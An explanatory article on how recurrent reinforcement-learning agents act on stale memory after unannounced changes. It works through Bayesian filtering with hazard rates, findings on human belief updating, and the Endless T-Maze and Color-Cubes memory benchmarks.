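# Stale Memory in Recurrent Agents: Acting on Old Information After an Unannounced Change

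## How an agent's memory goes out of date

A robot working on a floor divided into cells sees a red cube in column 2, row 3, and then turns to other work. When it is later told to fetch the cube, it returns to that cell and finds nothing, because somebody has moved the cube. The robot's sensors worked and it forgot nothing, but it acted on stale memory, which is information that was correct when the robot stored it and is now wrong because the world has changed.

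Any agent that acts partly on memory can make this mistake. It is especially hard to fix when the memory is a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to update, because the list has no entry labelled "red cube" that an engineer could date or correct.

### Why the agent needs a memory at all

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's network to earn more reward in the long run. In some tasks the current observation contains everything the agent needs, as the board very nearly does in chess. The robot's camera, however, stops showing the red cube as soon as the robot turns away. The robot's task is therefore partially observable, meaning that the current observation does not reveal everything that matters to the decision.

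The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it from operations research and explained it with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building whose corridors look much alike. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the agent's possible actions and the observations it may receive. It also gives the probability of each next state after each action, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation in the resulting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there.

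An agent without memory has to treat all places that look alike the same way, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Choosing at random among several actions helps somewhat. To do really well, the agent must use its past actions and observations. The ideal summary of them is a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world given everything observed so far. If the agent computes its belief correctly, no further detail of the past would improve its choices.

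This model already covers unannounced change. The cube's position is part of the state of the world, and the chance that somebody moves it is one of the transition probabilities. A robot with a correct belief would therefore start out nearly certain that the cube is at column 2, row 3 and grow less sure over time, even if it observed nothing relevant for an hour. Agents have stale memory because they store something cruder than this belief, or because they compute it from a model in which cubes stay where they are.

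### What the memory state keeps

Exact beliefs are usually too expensive to compute, so a trained agent carries a learned substitute, the memory state: a vector, or a set of vectors, that it passes from step to step and acts on. In a recurrent network this is the hidden state. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the general update as

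m(t+1) = U(m(t), a(t), o(t+1)),

where m(t) is the memory state at step t, a(t) the action just taken and o(t+1) the observation that follows it. They then split the function U into three parts:

m(t+1) = W(F(m(t)), E(a(t), o(t+1))).

F selects which parts of the old memory to keep, E encodes the new input, and W combines the two. In the LSTM, a common recurrent network, learned gates do much of this. Suppose the robot sees the red cube in a new cell. F has to remove the old position, E has to encode the new position from the camera image, and W has to store it where the rest of the network reads the cube's position. If any of the three fails, the robot can keep acting on the old position. If F removes too much, the robot also forgets the position of the blue cube, which has not moved.

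The update receives only m(t) and the latest input, so earlier observations can affect it only through whatever trace they left in m(t). Because m(t) stays the same size however long the episode runs, the network has to compress what it has observed. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (Morad, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation task in which the input is an image, the recurrent state is a latent map, and the agent ultimately needs its own pair of coordinates.

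Memory can be compressed only so far. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, considers an agent that must pick one of K equally likely targets when its current observation gives no hint. If its memory can take M different values, it picks correctly with probability at most min(1, M/K). A cube that may be in any of 64 cells therefore requires six bits. With two bits, or four values, the robot would find the cube at most one time in sixteen. A state made of a few hundred numbers has ample room for six bits, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the failure in the cube example. The more important question is which information training rewards the network for keeping.

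Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a hidden state needs to represent only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. In the continuous control problems they analyse, that part is the gradient of the value function, which measures how small changes in the world's state affect future performance. Their argument implies that if cubes never move on their own during training, the network is not rewarded for recording when it saw a cube or for lowering its confidence in the memory over time, because the memory's age does not affect the best action.

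A recurrent state, unlike a dated logbook, has no built-in record of when each item was stored. An item that the network retains perfectly is the same after three hundred steps as after three, so nothing in the item shows that it is old.

Some recurrent networks, however, do contain something like a clock. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to identify which of three stimuli had lasted longest. The agents used a state-space model, a recurrent network whose state evolves by a linear rule, and reached 88.1% accuracy on average. During the pauses between stimuli, 21.0% of the units became active one after another, and another 61.8% rose or fell steadily. With a particular mathematical initialisation, the sequence was present even before training. Networks that started from random values learned the task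 about equally well but never developed the sequence, so designers can't count on a network having a clock. Besides elapsed time, the robot needs to know how often cubes move, which the network can learn only from experience. A ten-minute-old memory of a cube's location is very reliable in a locked store room but nearly worthless in a busy workshop.

### What exactly makes a memory stale

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, give the definition a form that a program can compute. Their agents cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice with holes in it, carrying a written note for each cell that marks it as safe or dangerous. After the notes are complete, some cells change from ice to hole or from hole to ice. A note is stale when the cell's current type differs from its type when the note was stored, so a "safe" note is stale exactly when its cell has become a hole.

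By this definition, staleness depends on both the memory and the world, so inspecting the memory alone cannot reveal it. A stale note and a valid one can be identical word for word. Staleness can also be reversed without the robot learning anything. If somebody puts the red cube back in column 2, row 3, the robot's memory is right again.

Acting on stale memory can be worse than having no memory. In text-based trials where the changes came in clusters, Sun and Zhang found that GPT-4o, now an old language model, walked into a hole in 28.0% of episodes without notes and in 74.4% with unrevised notes. The model could read the current grid in both conditions, so it followed the outdated notes despite having the correct information. The notes therefore added nothing useful in that experiment and could only do harm. A robot that cannot see the whole floor would lose useful information by discarding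 its memory.

### How much notice the agent gets

The agent's options after a change depend largely on what it observes of the change. Suppose the robot remembers a red cube in column 2, row 3; a blue cube in column 5, row 1; and a green cube in column 6, row 6. Somebody then moves the red cube to column 4, row 7.

With a full update, the robot receives the new position and the colour together, and its task is to replace the old position with the new one. The *ALER* paper calls this rewriting and defines it strictly, requiring that the new content not depend on the old. Color-Cubes, one of the test environments from Shchendrigin and colleagues, is a grid world in which cubes jump to other cells at random. At its middle difficulty, it gives the agent this kind of update. An agent that still walks to the old cell had all the information it needed but failed to update its memory.

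A partial update shows that something changed but leaves out part of what changed. Color-Cubes does this at its highest difficulty, where the agent sees the cubes' new positions without their colours. The robot now sees three uncoloured cubes, at column 5, row 1; column 6, row 6; and column 4, row 7. If only one cube moved, the robot can work out that it was the red one, because the cells where blue and green stood are still occupied. It needs its old memory to do this. If it had wiped that memory at the first sign of change, it would know where the cubes are but not which colour each one is. *ALER* calls this kind of update "experience fusion" rather than rewriting, because the new content is a function of both the old content and the latest observation. If red and blue had both moved, two assignments of colours to cells would fit equally well. The robot should then keep both possibilities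 open and go to look at one of the two cubes, which would also settle the colour of the other.

Sometimes the robot receives no signal when the red cube moves, and discovers the change only when it reaches an empty cell. The empty cell shows that the remembered position is wrong, but not where the cube is now. The robot should discard that position, search for the cube, and decide how much of its other memory to doubt. The red cube may have been moved by accident, or somebody may have tidied the whole floor, making the remembered positions of the blue and green cubes wrong too.

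A later observation can also undermine a memory without directly contradicting it. The robot might pass column 2 and notice that a cupboard now fills rows 2 to 4. It has seen no empty cell, but its memory of the red cube is very unlikely to still be correct. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on shared memory in teams of agents, tests 200 conversational cases of this type from a benchmark called STALE. In such cases the agent has to know that two different facts are connected, which takes more than comparing two values for the same fact.

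The hardest situation is one in which the robot gets no evidence of the change. The cube moves while the robot stands at its charging point, and the robot observes exactly what it would have observed if the cube had stayed put. No processing of those observations can detect the move. The robot can become less confident as time passes, at a pace set by the hazard rate, the probability at each step that the remembered fact changes. Or it can make a check, which means taking an action to observe again whether the fact still holds. A check takes time and energy. A POMDP can represent a check directly because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. The robot can therefore compare a check with any other action by expected reward.

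A silent change sends the agent no signal when it happens. The quiet spell at the charging point and the empty cell can therefore belong to the same silent change, before and after the evidence arrives. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes how waiting for evidence can cost money. A software assistant looks up a friend's phone number, pays the friend and stores the payment details. The number later passes to someone else, but the assistant isn't told. At the next request it reuses the stored details and pays a stranger, and the first sign of the error may come after the money has gone.

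Ren and Zhang compared existing systems for maintaining the memory of language agents and found that most wait for a trigger, such as a new document, a retraction, a new version number, or a user's correction. Others check each record every time they use it, however much work that takes. A silent change produces no trigger. Checking the memory for internal contradictions does not reveal the change either, because the stored facts are still consistent with one another.

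### Forgetting, outdated weights and replay buffers

Forgetting is close to the opposite fault. An agent that forgets has lost or blurred information that is still correct, while an agent with stale memory has kept information intact after it stopped being true. A robot that forgets, for example, has lost the location of a red cube that hasn't moved. Protecting stored information against interference reduces forgetting, but indiscriminate protection also makes stale information harder to remove. A test that only measures whether an agent can hold a cue for a thousand steps will therefore reward the same retention that later sends an agent with stale memory to the cube's old location.

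A network's weights, the adjustable parameters it learns in training, can become outdated. They normally stay fixed once training ends, while the memory state changes at every step and usually starts afresh with each episode. A language model that names last year's champion has an outdated association in its weights. Sun and Zhang distinguish this problem, and the methods for editing such associations, from their own subject, which is a claim the agent stored through experience. However, weights can also cause stale memory. A network trained only among motionless cubes learns to hold on to positions too firmly, so its memory will repeatedly go stale in a workshop where cubes get moved. Correcting a stored position fixes only that error, so preventing more of them requires different training.

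The last distinction is mostly a matter of vocabulary, but it can confuse people who search the literature for "stale" and "recurrent". Many reinforcement learning algorithms save past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. To resume training in the middle of an episode, a recurrent network needs a starting memory state, and one solution is to save the state it had at the time. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, note that the saved state becomes less and less accurate as training changes the network's weights. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect "recurrent state staleness", and *Acme* (2020), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement learning, uses the phrase "stale recurrent states".

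These hidden states are out of date with respect to the network, whether or not the world has changed. The red cube may not have moved, but the old weights encoded its position in a way that the new weights no longer decode correctly. This problem arises during training and ends when the weights stop changing. The remedies all recompute the state. With "burn-in", the network first runs through some earlier observations, without learning from them, to arrive at a usable state. According to Clark and colleagues, Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, R2D2, used 40 such observations before each training sequence of 80. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes a remedy for an algorithm that trains only on fresh data. The same mismatch appears there after the first small batch of updates, and the program can refresh the hidden states before each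 further pass over the data.

One can also tell the two problems apart by what fixes them. If a recurrent state from a replay buffer is stale, feeding the recorded observations through the current weights repairs it. This doesn't help the robot, because its recorded observations show a red cube in column 2, row 3, no matter how recent the weights are.

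## Calculating what the agent ought to believe

To judge whether an agent relies too much on an old memory, a tester needs to know how likely the memory is to still be correct. Bayesian filtering calculates this from the agent's observations and the rate at which the world changes, giving the belief that a perfect reasoner would hold at each step. Some trained networks learn to approximate this calculation. Even when a network does not, a tester can compare its behaviour with the ideal belief to see whether it abandons old information too late, too early or at about the right time.

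To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the red cube is always in either cell A (column 2, row 3) or cell B (column 4, row 7). At every step, the robot gets a blurry camera image from across the room that indicates the correct cell 73% of the time and the other cell otherwise. There is also a 5% chance at every step that somebody moves the cube to the other cell, so the hazard rate H is 0.05. The robot gets no notice of a move.

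### Predict, then correct

A Bayesian filter alternates between two steps. It predicts by adjusting the previous belief for the chance that the world has since changed, then corrects that prediction with the new observation.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the cube is in A. The cube will be in A at the next step if it was there and stayed, or if it was in B and somebody moved it. The predicted probability of A is therefore 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The robot then gets an image that points to B. Such an image appears 27% of the time when the cube is in A and 73% of the time when it is in B, so the robot multiplies 0.86 by 0.27 and the remaining 0.14 by 0.73. That gives 0.232 for A and 0.102 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives a 69% probability for A. If the robot had skipped the prediction, it would still be 77% sure that the cube is in A.

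Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments*, write the same two operations for any number of states:

P(n, i) ∝ f(i, x(n)) × Σ over j of e(i, j) × P(n−1, j)

P(n, i) is the belief, after observation n, that the world is in state i. The term e(i, j) is the probability that the world goes from state j to state i between two observations, and f(i, x(n)) is the probability of observing x(n) in state i. The sum is the prediction and the factor f is the correction. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one. Like a recurrent agent, the filter carries forward only a summary of its past, so it has no unfair access to old data when the two are compared.

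### The rule for two possible states

With two states, a single number can express the whole belief. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) write the filter so that each observation adds to or subtracts from that number.

Let qA and qB be the probabilities, after the previous observation, that the cube is in cell A or cell B. The log-odds are L = log(qA/qB), where log is the natural logarithm. At L = 0 the robot is undecided, at L = 3 it is 95% sure of A, and at L = −3 it is 95% sure of B. The log-likelihood ratio, LLR, measures the evidence in one observation. To calculate it, divide the observation's probability if the cube is in A by its probability if the cube is in B, then take the logarithm. For the blurry camera, log(0.73/0.27) is almost exactly 1, so an image pointing to A has an LLR of 1 and an image pointing to B has an LLR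 of −1.

The prediction step gives (1−H)qA + H·qB for cell A and H·qA + (1−H)qB for cell B. The correction multiplies each by the probability of the new observation. Taking the ratio of the two results removes the scaling factor, and taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition:

L(n) = LLR(n) + log{ [(1−H)qA + H·qB] / [H·qA + (1−H)qB] }

Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by H·qB and write exp(L(n−1)) for qA/qB. Taking exp(L(n−1)) out of the numerator then gives the rule as Glaze and colleagues state it:

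L(n) = ψ(L(n−1), H) + LLR(n)

ψ(L, H) = L + log[(1−H)/H + exp(−L)] − log[(1−H)/H + exp(L)]

L(n) is the belief after observation n. ψ (psi) is the prior, the part of the old belief that the agent should carry into the next step before it observes anything new.

How much of its earlier belief L the agent should keep depends on H. When H is 0, the fraction in the derivation reduces to qA/qB, so ψ equals L. The agent carries its whole belief forward, and that belief can grow without limit. When H is 0.5, (1−H)/H is 1 and the three terms of ψ cancel to 0. The cube is then as likely to move as to stay, so the agent should use only the latest image. When H is above 0.5, ψ takes the opposite sign from L because the cube is more likely to move than to stay at each step.

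For rates between 0 and 0.5, the prior has an upper limit. As L becomes large, exp(−L) approaches 0 and exp(L) becomes much larger than the constant added to it, so the last logarithm cancels the first L and leaves log[(1−H)/H]. With H = 0.05, the limit is log 19, or 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The limit exists because even a robot that was certain of the cube's current position would have to allow a 5% chance of a move before the next step.

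Weak beliefs instead fade in proportion to their strength. Near L = 0 the prior is roughly (1−2H)L, so at H = 0.05 the robot loses about a tenth of its log-odds at each step. An engineer could build only this proportional leak, which is much simpler than the full rule, but its accuracy depends on how it is tuned. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, tried a leak that matches the ideal rule around its settling point. Its accuracy levels off at about 84% however strong the evidence becomes, while the ideal rule approaches 100%. A better-tuned leak does much better. Barendregt, Josić and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations*, found that several simplified rules can nearly match the ideal rule's accuracy while producing very different distributions of belief.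 A tester who only counts correct choices could therefore approve an agent whose confidence is badly wrong.

### How fast the belief should reverse

Suppose the images point to A twenty times in a row. A camera with a 27% error rate would hardly ever do this, but the example makes the rule easy to follow. Starting from 0, the ideal belief rises to 1.00, 1.89, 2.60, 3.07 and 3.31, and settles near 3.49, which is a 97% probability of A. At that level, the prediction step removes as much as each new image adds.

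Then somebody moves the cube to B, and the images start pointing there. After one contrary image the belief in A is 1.49, or 82%. After two it is 0.29, or 57%. The third brings it to −0.74, so the robot should now go to B.

A robot that assumes H = 0 has added up its evidence and stands at 20. Twenty contrary images bring it back to 0, and it needs a twenty-first before it prefers B. If the cube had stayed put for a thousand images, this robot would need 1,001 contrary ones. The ideal robot would still need three, because its belief would have stopped growing long before. Without a hazard rate, the agent takes longer to notice a change after a longer quiet period, because its confidence keeps growing.

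### When no observations arrive

If the robot is at its charging point and sees nothing, LLR is 0 and only the prediction step remains. A probability p that the memory is right becomes (1−H)p + H(1−p), which moves it closer to 0.5 by a factor of 1−2H. Starting from certainty, the probability after t steps is

p(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1−2H)^t

With H = 0.05, this probability is about 0.80 after 5 steps, 0.67 after 10 and 0.56 after 20. It never falls below 0.5, because somebody may have moved the cube away and back. The probability that nobody has touched the cube is lower, at 0.95^20, or about 0.36, after 20 steps. A remains the better guess throughout, so the robot never goes to B because of falling confidence alone, but checking becomes more worthwhile as its confidence falls.

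Veliz-Cuba and colleagues give each direction of change its own rate. When the rates differ, the agent's best guess can reverse without a new observation. For example, if an open door closes with probability 0.2 at each step and a closed door opens with probability 0.02, an agent that saw the door open should consider it more likely closed than open from the fourth step onwards.

Robotics researchers usually model an object that leaves its place and does not return, so the probability that it is still there decays towards 0 instead of 0.5. *PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) gives this probability after time t as the survival function exp[−(t/λ)^k], where λ sets the timescale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and an object that has stayed for an hour is as likely to move in the next minute as one that has just arrived. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with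 time, and if k is below 1, it falls. *PreSIST* estimates the curve from the scene around the object, since a car at a traffic light will probably leave within tens of seconds and the same car in a parking spot may stay for hours. *Perpetua* (2025) adds a second filter for reappearance, which suits cases such as an office door that is open on weekdays and closed at weekends.

Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, measured how much this decay improves predictions. In 120 simulated sequences, a robot visited the same rooms eight times, at intervals of half a day to seven days, and had to predict which objects would still be in place at the next visit. Predictions were scored by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily; lower is better. A map that treats every remembered position as certain scored 2.470, while a filter with one hazard rate for all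 objects scored 0.341. Most of that difference came from giving up certainty, since the same map scored 0.344 when its 100% was replaced with a probability fitted to other data. That map still treated a mug and a refrigerator alike. A filter with a separate rate for each object scored 0.265.

### What a wrong hazard rate costs

An agent rarely knows the true rate. The table shows the results of the two-state rule, under different assumed rates, for the run of twenty images for A followed by images for B.

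| Assumed H | Ceiling on the prior | Belief after twenty images for A | Contrary images needed to prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 7.45 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 5.14 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 3.49 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Much of the benefit comes from assuming any nonzero rate of change. A robot that assumes a rate of one in a thousand, fifty times too low, still recovers in a third of the time the H = 0 robot takes. A robot that assumes a rate four times too high switches too easily, because one contrary image is enough to send it to B and more than a quarter of the images are wrong.

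Barendregt and colleagues found the same pattern over long runs. An agent that assumes too high a rate discards useful evidence, so noise causes more errors and its accuracy levels off lower between changes. An agent that assumes too low a rate recovers slowly after each change. The choice of rate matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because an agent does well with very clear evidence and badly with very poor evidence whatever rate it assumes. They measure difficulty by how much evidence, in log-odds, an agent gains on average between two changes, and accuracy is most sensitive to the assumed rate when this is about 5. The blurry camera supplies roughly 9, so the robot is not far from the range where a wrong rate reduces accuracy most.

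*Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* (Parés-Pujolràs, Kelly and Murphy, 2025) reports accuracy for both extremes in a task with a hazard rate of 0.1. The ideal rule chose correctly in 87.5% of trials. Adding up all the evidence, as if H were 0, gave 75.5%, and using only the last observation, as if H were 0.5, gave 79.7%. In this task, never forgetting earlier evidence therefore led to more errors than ignoring it.

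A robot acting on correct beliefs still faces a trade-off between leaving missing objects on its map and deleting objects that are still in place. Canh and colleagues deleted an object from the map once the probability that it was still in place fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the map kept 13.7% of the objects that had gone, and 4.5% of its deletions removed an object that was still in place. With a threshold of 0.5, it kept only 1.9% of the objects that had gone, but 8.5% of its deletions were mistaken.

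### How closely people follow the rule

Psychologists have tested the two-state rule on people, and their method is also useful for testing artificial agents. They fit the rule to a person's choices with H left free, and the best-fitting value of H is the hazard rate the person seems to assume.

In one of Glaze and colleagues' two tasks, 48 people saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. Stars farther from the middle were stronger evidence. The source switched at a rate between 0.05 and 0.95, which stayed fixed within a block of trials and which participants weren't told. Their assumed rates rose with the true ones, but with a typical slope of only 0.40, where 1 would be perfect tracking. They overestimated low rates and underestimated high ones. In sessions with feedback on each answer at the start and end of a block, the slope rose to 0.56.

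The other task showed 13 people a cloud of dots whose direction of motion reversed either 0.1 or 2 times per second on average. The fitted rates were 0.37 and 1.13. Expecting stability reduced accuracy just after a reversal. With weak motion and less than 300 milliseconds of viewing since the last reversal, people were right in only 7% of trials in the slow condition, against 40% in the fast one. They were mostly still reporting the old direction. With longer viewing, accuracy was higher in the slow condition, at 84% against 70%.

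People can come much closer to the true rate. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues showed 20 participants up to ten patches per trial, drawn from one of two overlapping sources, and asked which source was active at the end. The true rate was 0.1, and the average fitted rate was 0.092. Participants were right 83.8% of the time, better than both simple strategies but short of the ideal 87.5%. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024) gave 90 people a similar task and told them only that switches were not very likely. The participants most prone to psychotic experiences gave less weight to late evidence, so their beliefs were slower to change.

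The problem is harder when the hazard rate itself changes without notice. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, Filipowicz, Glaze and colleagues (2020) asked 78 people to predict which side a tone would come from, while the hazard rate moved between 0.01, 0.30 and 0.99 at unannounced points. People were typically less accurate than a fully adaptive Bayesian learner, by 11 percentage points at the low rate, 4 at the middle rate and 29 at the high rate. A world that switches almost every time is as predictable as one that almost never does, but most participants could not exploit that predictability.

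The assumed rate can also depend on the person's role. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* compares people who only watched cues with people whose observations were the outcomes of their own choices. The watchers assumed a rate of 0.191 and the choosers 0.115, while the true rate was 0.083 in stable blocks and 0.167 in volatile ones. The choosers were more accurate than the watchers in the stable blocks and less accurate in the volatile ones, as the rule predicts.

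People can misjudge whether a change has occurred even when they know how likely it is. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, told 30 people both the probability of a change and the reliability of the signals. The participants still overreacted when changes were rare and signals noisy, and underreacted when changes were more likely and signals precise. A test of an artificial agent should therefore vary both quantities, since an agent can respond well at one combination and badly at another.

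### More than two places, and an unknown rate

Real memory tasks usually have more than two states. If the cube may be in any of 64 cells and somebody moves it to a random other cell with probability 0.05 per step, the belief in the remembered cell falls from certainty to about 36% after 20 steps without observations. Every other cell then has a probability of about 1%, so the remembered cell is still by far the best place to look. If the robot finds it empty, the filter spreads the whole belief evenly over the other 63. The general formula still applies with more states, but Veliz-Cuba and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of alternatives grows. The belief can also become very large, because three cubes in 64 cells have 249,984 possible arrangements. The filter cannot avoid this by treating each cube separately if somebody may tidy the whole floor at once.

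The two-state rule also takes the change rate H as given. An agent that must learn H faces a circular problem, because it needs to know when changes happened to estimate H, and it needs H to infer when they happened. The ideal observer of Radillo and colleagues keeps a probability for every combination of present state and number of changes so far. Each possible count gives an estimate of the rate. For example, if the observer starts with no preference among rates, two changes in 40 intervals give an average estimate of 3/42, or about 0.07. With N states and n observations there are about N × n combinations, so the storage grows with each observation. A recurrent network with a fixed-size memory state cannot do this exactly. Radillo and colleagues derive a compressed version that performs comparably when the observations are not too noisy.

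Canh and colleagues learn a rate for each object with two running numbers, a and b. Roughly, a grows for each day the object stays and b for each time it leaves, and the chance that it stays one more day is a/(a+b). With their settings, a mug expected to stay two days starts at 0.61. After twenty days in the same place it reaches about 0.76, while a mug that moved every second day would be near 0.57. The robot keeps both numbers when the mug moves, so it doesn't have to learn again that this mug moves often.

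The starting values come from similar objects in earlier data, and they can be badly wrong in a different environment. Canh and colleagues tuned filters on simulated rooms, where objects often stayed for weeks, then applied them to a small set of real rooms where people had rearranged things between nearly every pair of visits. Their own filter's score worsened to 1.528, and letting it adjust the overall rate improved this only to 1.277. When they refitted everything on the other real rooms, a single hazard rate for all objects scored 0.427, better than the 0.498 for individual rates.

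## Testing an agent for stale memory

To find out whether an agent revises its memory, a tester has to make a remembered fact false at a known moment and then watch what the agent does. Most memory tests in reinforcement learning keep the fact true until the episode ends. In January 2026, Shchendrigin and colleagues published two environments, Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes, in which remembered facts become outdated before the episode ends.

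### Endless T-Maze

The classic T-Maze is a corridor that ends in a junction. The agent sees a cue at the start, "left" or "right", and has to remember it until it reaches the junction. Endless T-Maze joins several of these corridors into a chain. Each corridor begins with a new cue, which makes the previous one irrelevant.

At every step the agent observes three numbers. The first two are the cue, with (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, and the third is the agent's position along the corridor, from 0 to 1. After the first step in a corridor, the environment replaces the cue with (0, 0). The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. A correct turn gives a reward of 1, a wrong turn gives -1, and every other step gives -0.01 to discourage delay.

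Shchendrigin and colleagues used chains of one, three, five and ten corridors. A single corridor tests only retention, and each further corridor requires the agent to rewrite its memory once more. In the fixed mode, every corridor has the same length, either 5 or 10 steps. In the random mode, the environment draws each corridor's length at random, up to that maximum. With fixed lengths, an agent whose memory fades on a suitable schedule could pass without learning to replace one cue with another. Random lengths remove that shortcut, and one agent scored perfectly on three fixed corridors of length 10 but scored zero when the lengths varied.

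A success rate does not show why an agent failed. If each cue is equally likely to be left or right, an agent that stores the first cue and never replaces it takes the first turn correctly and has a 50% chance of taking each later turn correctly. It completes ten corridors about once in 512 episodes, while an agent that guesses at every junction does so about once in 1,024. Both would score zero in a normal test. To separate them, the tester can sort the episodes by whether the second cue matched the first. At the second junction, the agent with stale memory is always right when the cues match and always wrong when they differ, while the guesser is right half the time in both cases.

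### Color-Cubes

In Color-Cubes, the agent moves on a square grid that holds several cubes, each a different colour. An episode consists of several sub-episodes. At the start of each one, the agent receives a target colour and a full update on its position and the position and colour of every cube. It then has to walk to the target cube and perform an "interact" action.

A successful interaction earns a reward of 1. The environment then teleports the collected cube to a random free cell, sets a new target colour and sends another update. On all other steps, one of the non-target cubes teleports with a fixed probability, which also triggers an update. If nothing teleports, the agent receives no update and has to act from memory. Moving away from the target incurs a small penalty. The episode ends when the agent has completed every sub-episode or runs out of time.

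Trivial mode has one cube and one target, so the agent doesn't need to rewrite its memory. Medium mode has several cubes and targets, and each update gives positions and colours. In Extreme mode, the teleport updates give only positions. Shchendrigin and colleagues used three cubes, three sub-episodes, a five-by-five grid and a teleport probability of 0.3 per step for both Medium and Extreme.

These rules allow a shortcut in Medium mode. Only non-target cubes teleport at random, so the target cube stays put during the search, and the agent learns its position when it receives the target colour. The agent could remember that one cell, ignore every teleport on the way, and do the same for the next target. Because it receives a full update at the start of each sub-episode, it does not need the earlier teleports, although Shchendrigin and colleagues write that it can complete the second and third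 sub-episodes only if it has kept track of all of them. Medium mode therefore seems to require two rewrites per episode, about as many as a chain of three corridors. Extreme mode requires the agent to track teleports if the update that comes with a new target also leaves out the colours.

### An Extreme update worked by hand

Assume that it does, and that the agent sees the colours only once, at the start. The target is the red cube, at column 1, row 4, written (1, 4). The blue cube is at (3, 2) and the green cube is at (5, 5).

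On its way to the red cube, the agent receives a list of occupied cells without colours: (1, 4), (2, 1) and (5, 5). The only differences from its memory are that (3, 2) is missing and (2, 1) is new, so blue has moved to (2, 1). A second list contains (1, 4), (2, 1) and (4, 3). This time (5, 5) is missing and (4, 3) is new, so green has moved to (4, 3).

The agent collects the red cube, which teleports. The new target is blue, and the new list is (2, 1), (3, 5) and (4, 3). Red must be at (3, 5), and the agent should go to (2, 1) for blue. An agent that still remembers the original positions would walk to (3, 2) and find nothing there.

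Each inference depends on the one before. Suppose the agent ignored the first list and then tried to use the second. The second list lacks two cells from the agent's original memory, (3, 2) and (5, 5), and has two new ones, (2, 1) and (4, 3). Blue could be in either new cell, so missing one update has made the next ambiguous, even though the environment moved only one cube at a time.

### What a score of zero shows

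Shchendrigin and colleagues tested five kinds of agent on Color-Cubes: an LSTM, a transformer (GTrXL), two that store their memory in a matrix (FFM and SHM), and a network with no memory. In Trivial mode, GTrXL, FFM and SHM scored 1.00, the LSTM scored 0.52, and the network with no memory scored 0.00. In Medium and Extreme modes, every agent scored 0.00.

Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that these memory mechanisms may not suit tasks in which forgetting alone does not help. The zeros show that none of the agents, as trained, could complete the task, but they are weak evidence for this explanation because the failures could have several other causes.

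An episode counts as a success only if the agent completes all three sub-episodes. An agent that independently completed each one with probability 1/6 would succeed about once in 216 episodes, a rate of 0.0046, which is printed as 0.00. For Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues also counted how many corridors the weaker agents passed before failing. Two of those agents typically passed all but one corridor in chains of three and five. A similar count of completed sub-episodes would show whether the Color-Cubes agents learned nothing or almost enough to succeed.

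The step from Trivial to Medium also introduces more cubes, more targets and teleports at once, so nobody can tell which of them made the agents fail. A tester could add them one at a time, starting with three cubes, one target and no teleports. The LSTM agent's result is particularly hard to interpret because the agent failed about half of the Trivial episodes, in which nothing changes. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly in grid worlds.

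Training may have been too short. Every agent had two million steps of experience, but according to the published settings, FFM and SHM collected 65,536 steps before each round of learning, which allows only about 30 rounds. The LSTM agent collected 2,048 steps at a time and had nearly a thousand. Shchendrigin and colleagues later trained agents on other tasks for 6 million to 30 million steps, but they did not report new scores for Color-Cubes.

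The reward scheme can also lead an agent to score zero. One of those later tasks shows the agent a cue for one of eight branches, and the agent has to choose that branch at the end of a corridor. The reward is 1 for a right choice and -1 for a wrong one, so an agent that guesses can expect to lose about 0.75. An agent that never chooses loses only 0.20 in step penalties before time runs out. The LSTM agent scored 0.00 on this task even when the cue never changed, below the 0.125 it would have got by guessing. It probably learned not to choose because it lost less reward that way. An agent that has lost track of the target in Color-Cubes has a similar reason to stand still, since it gets a penalty for moving away from the target.

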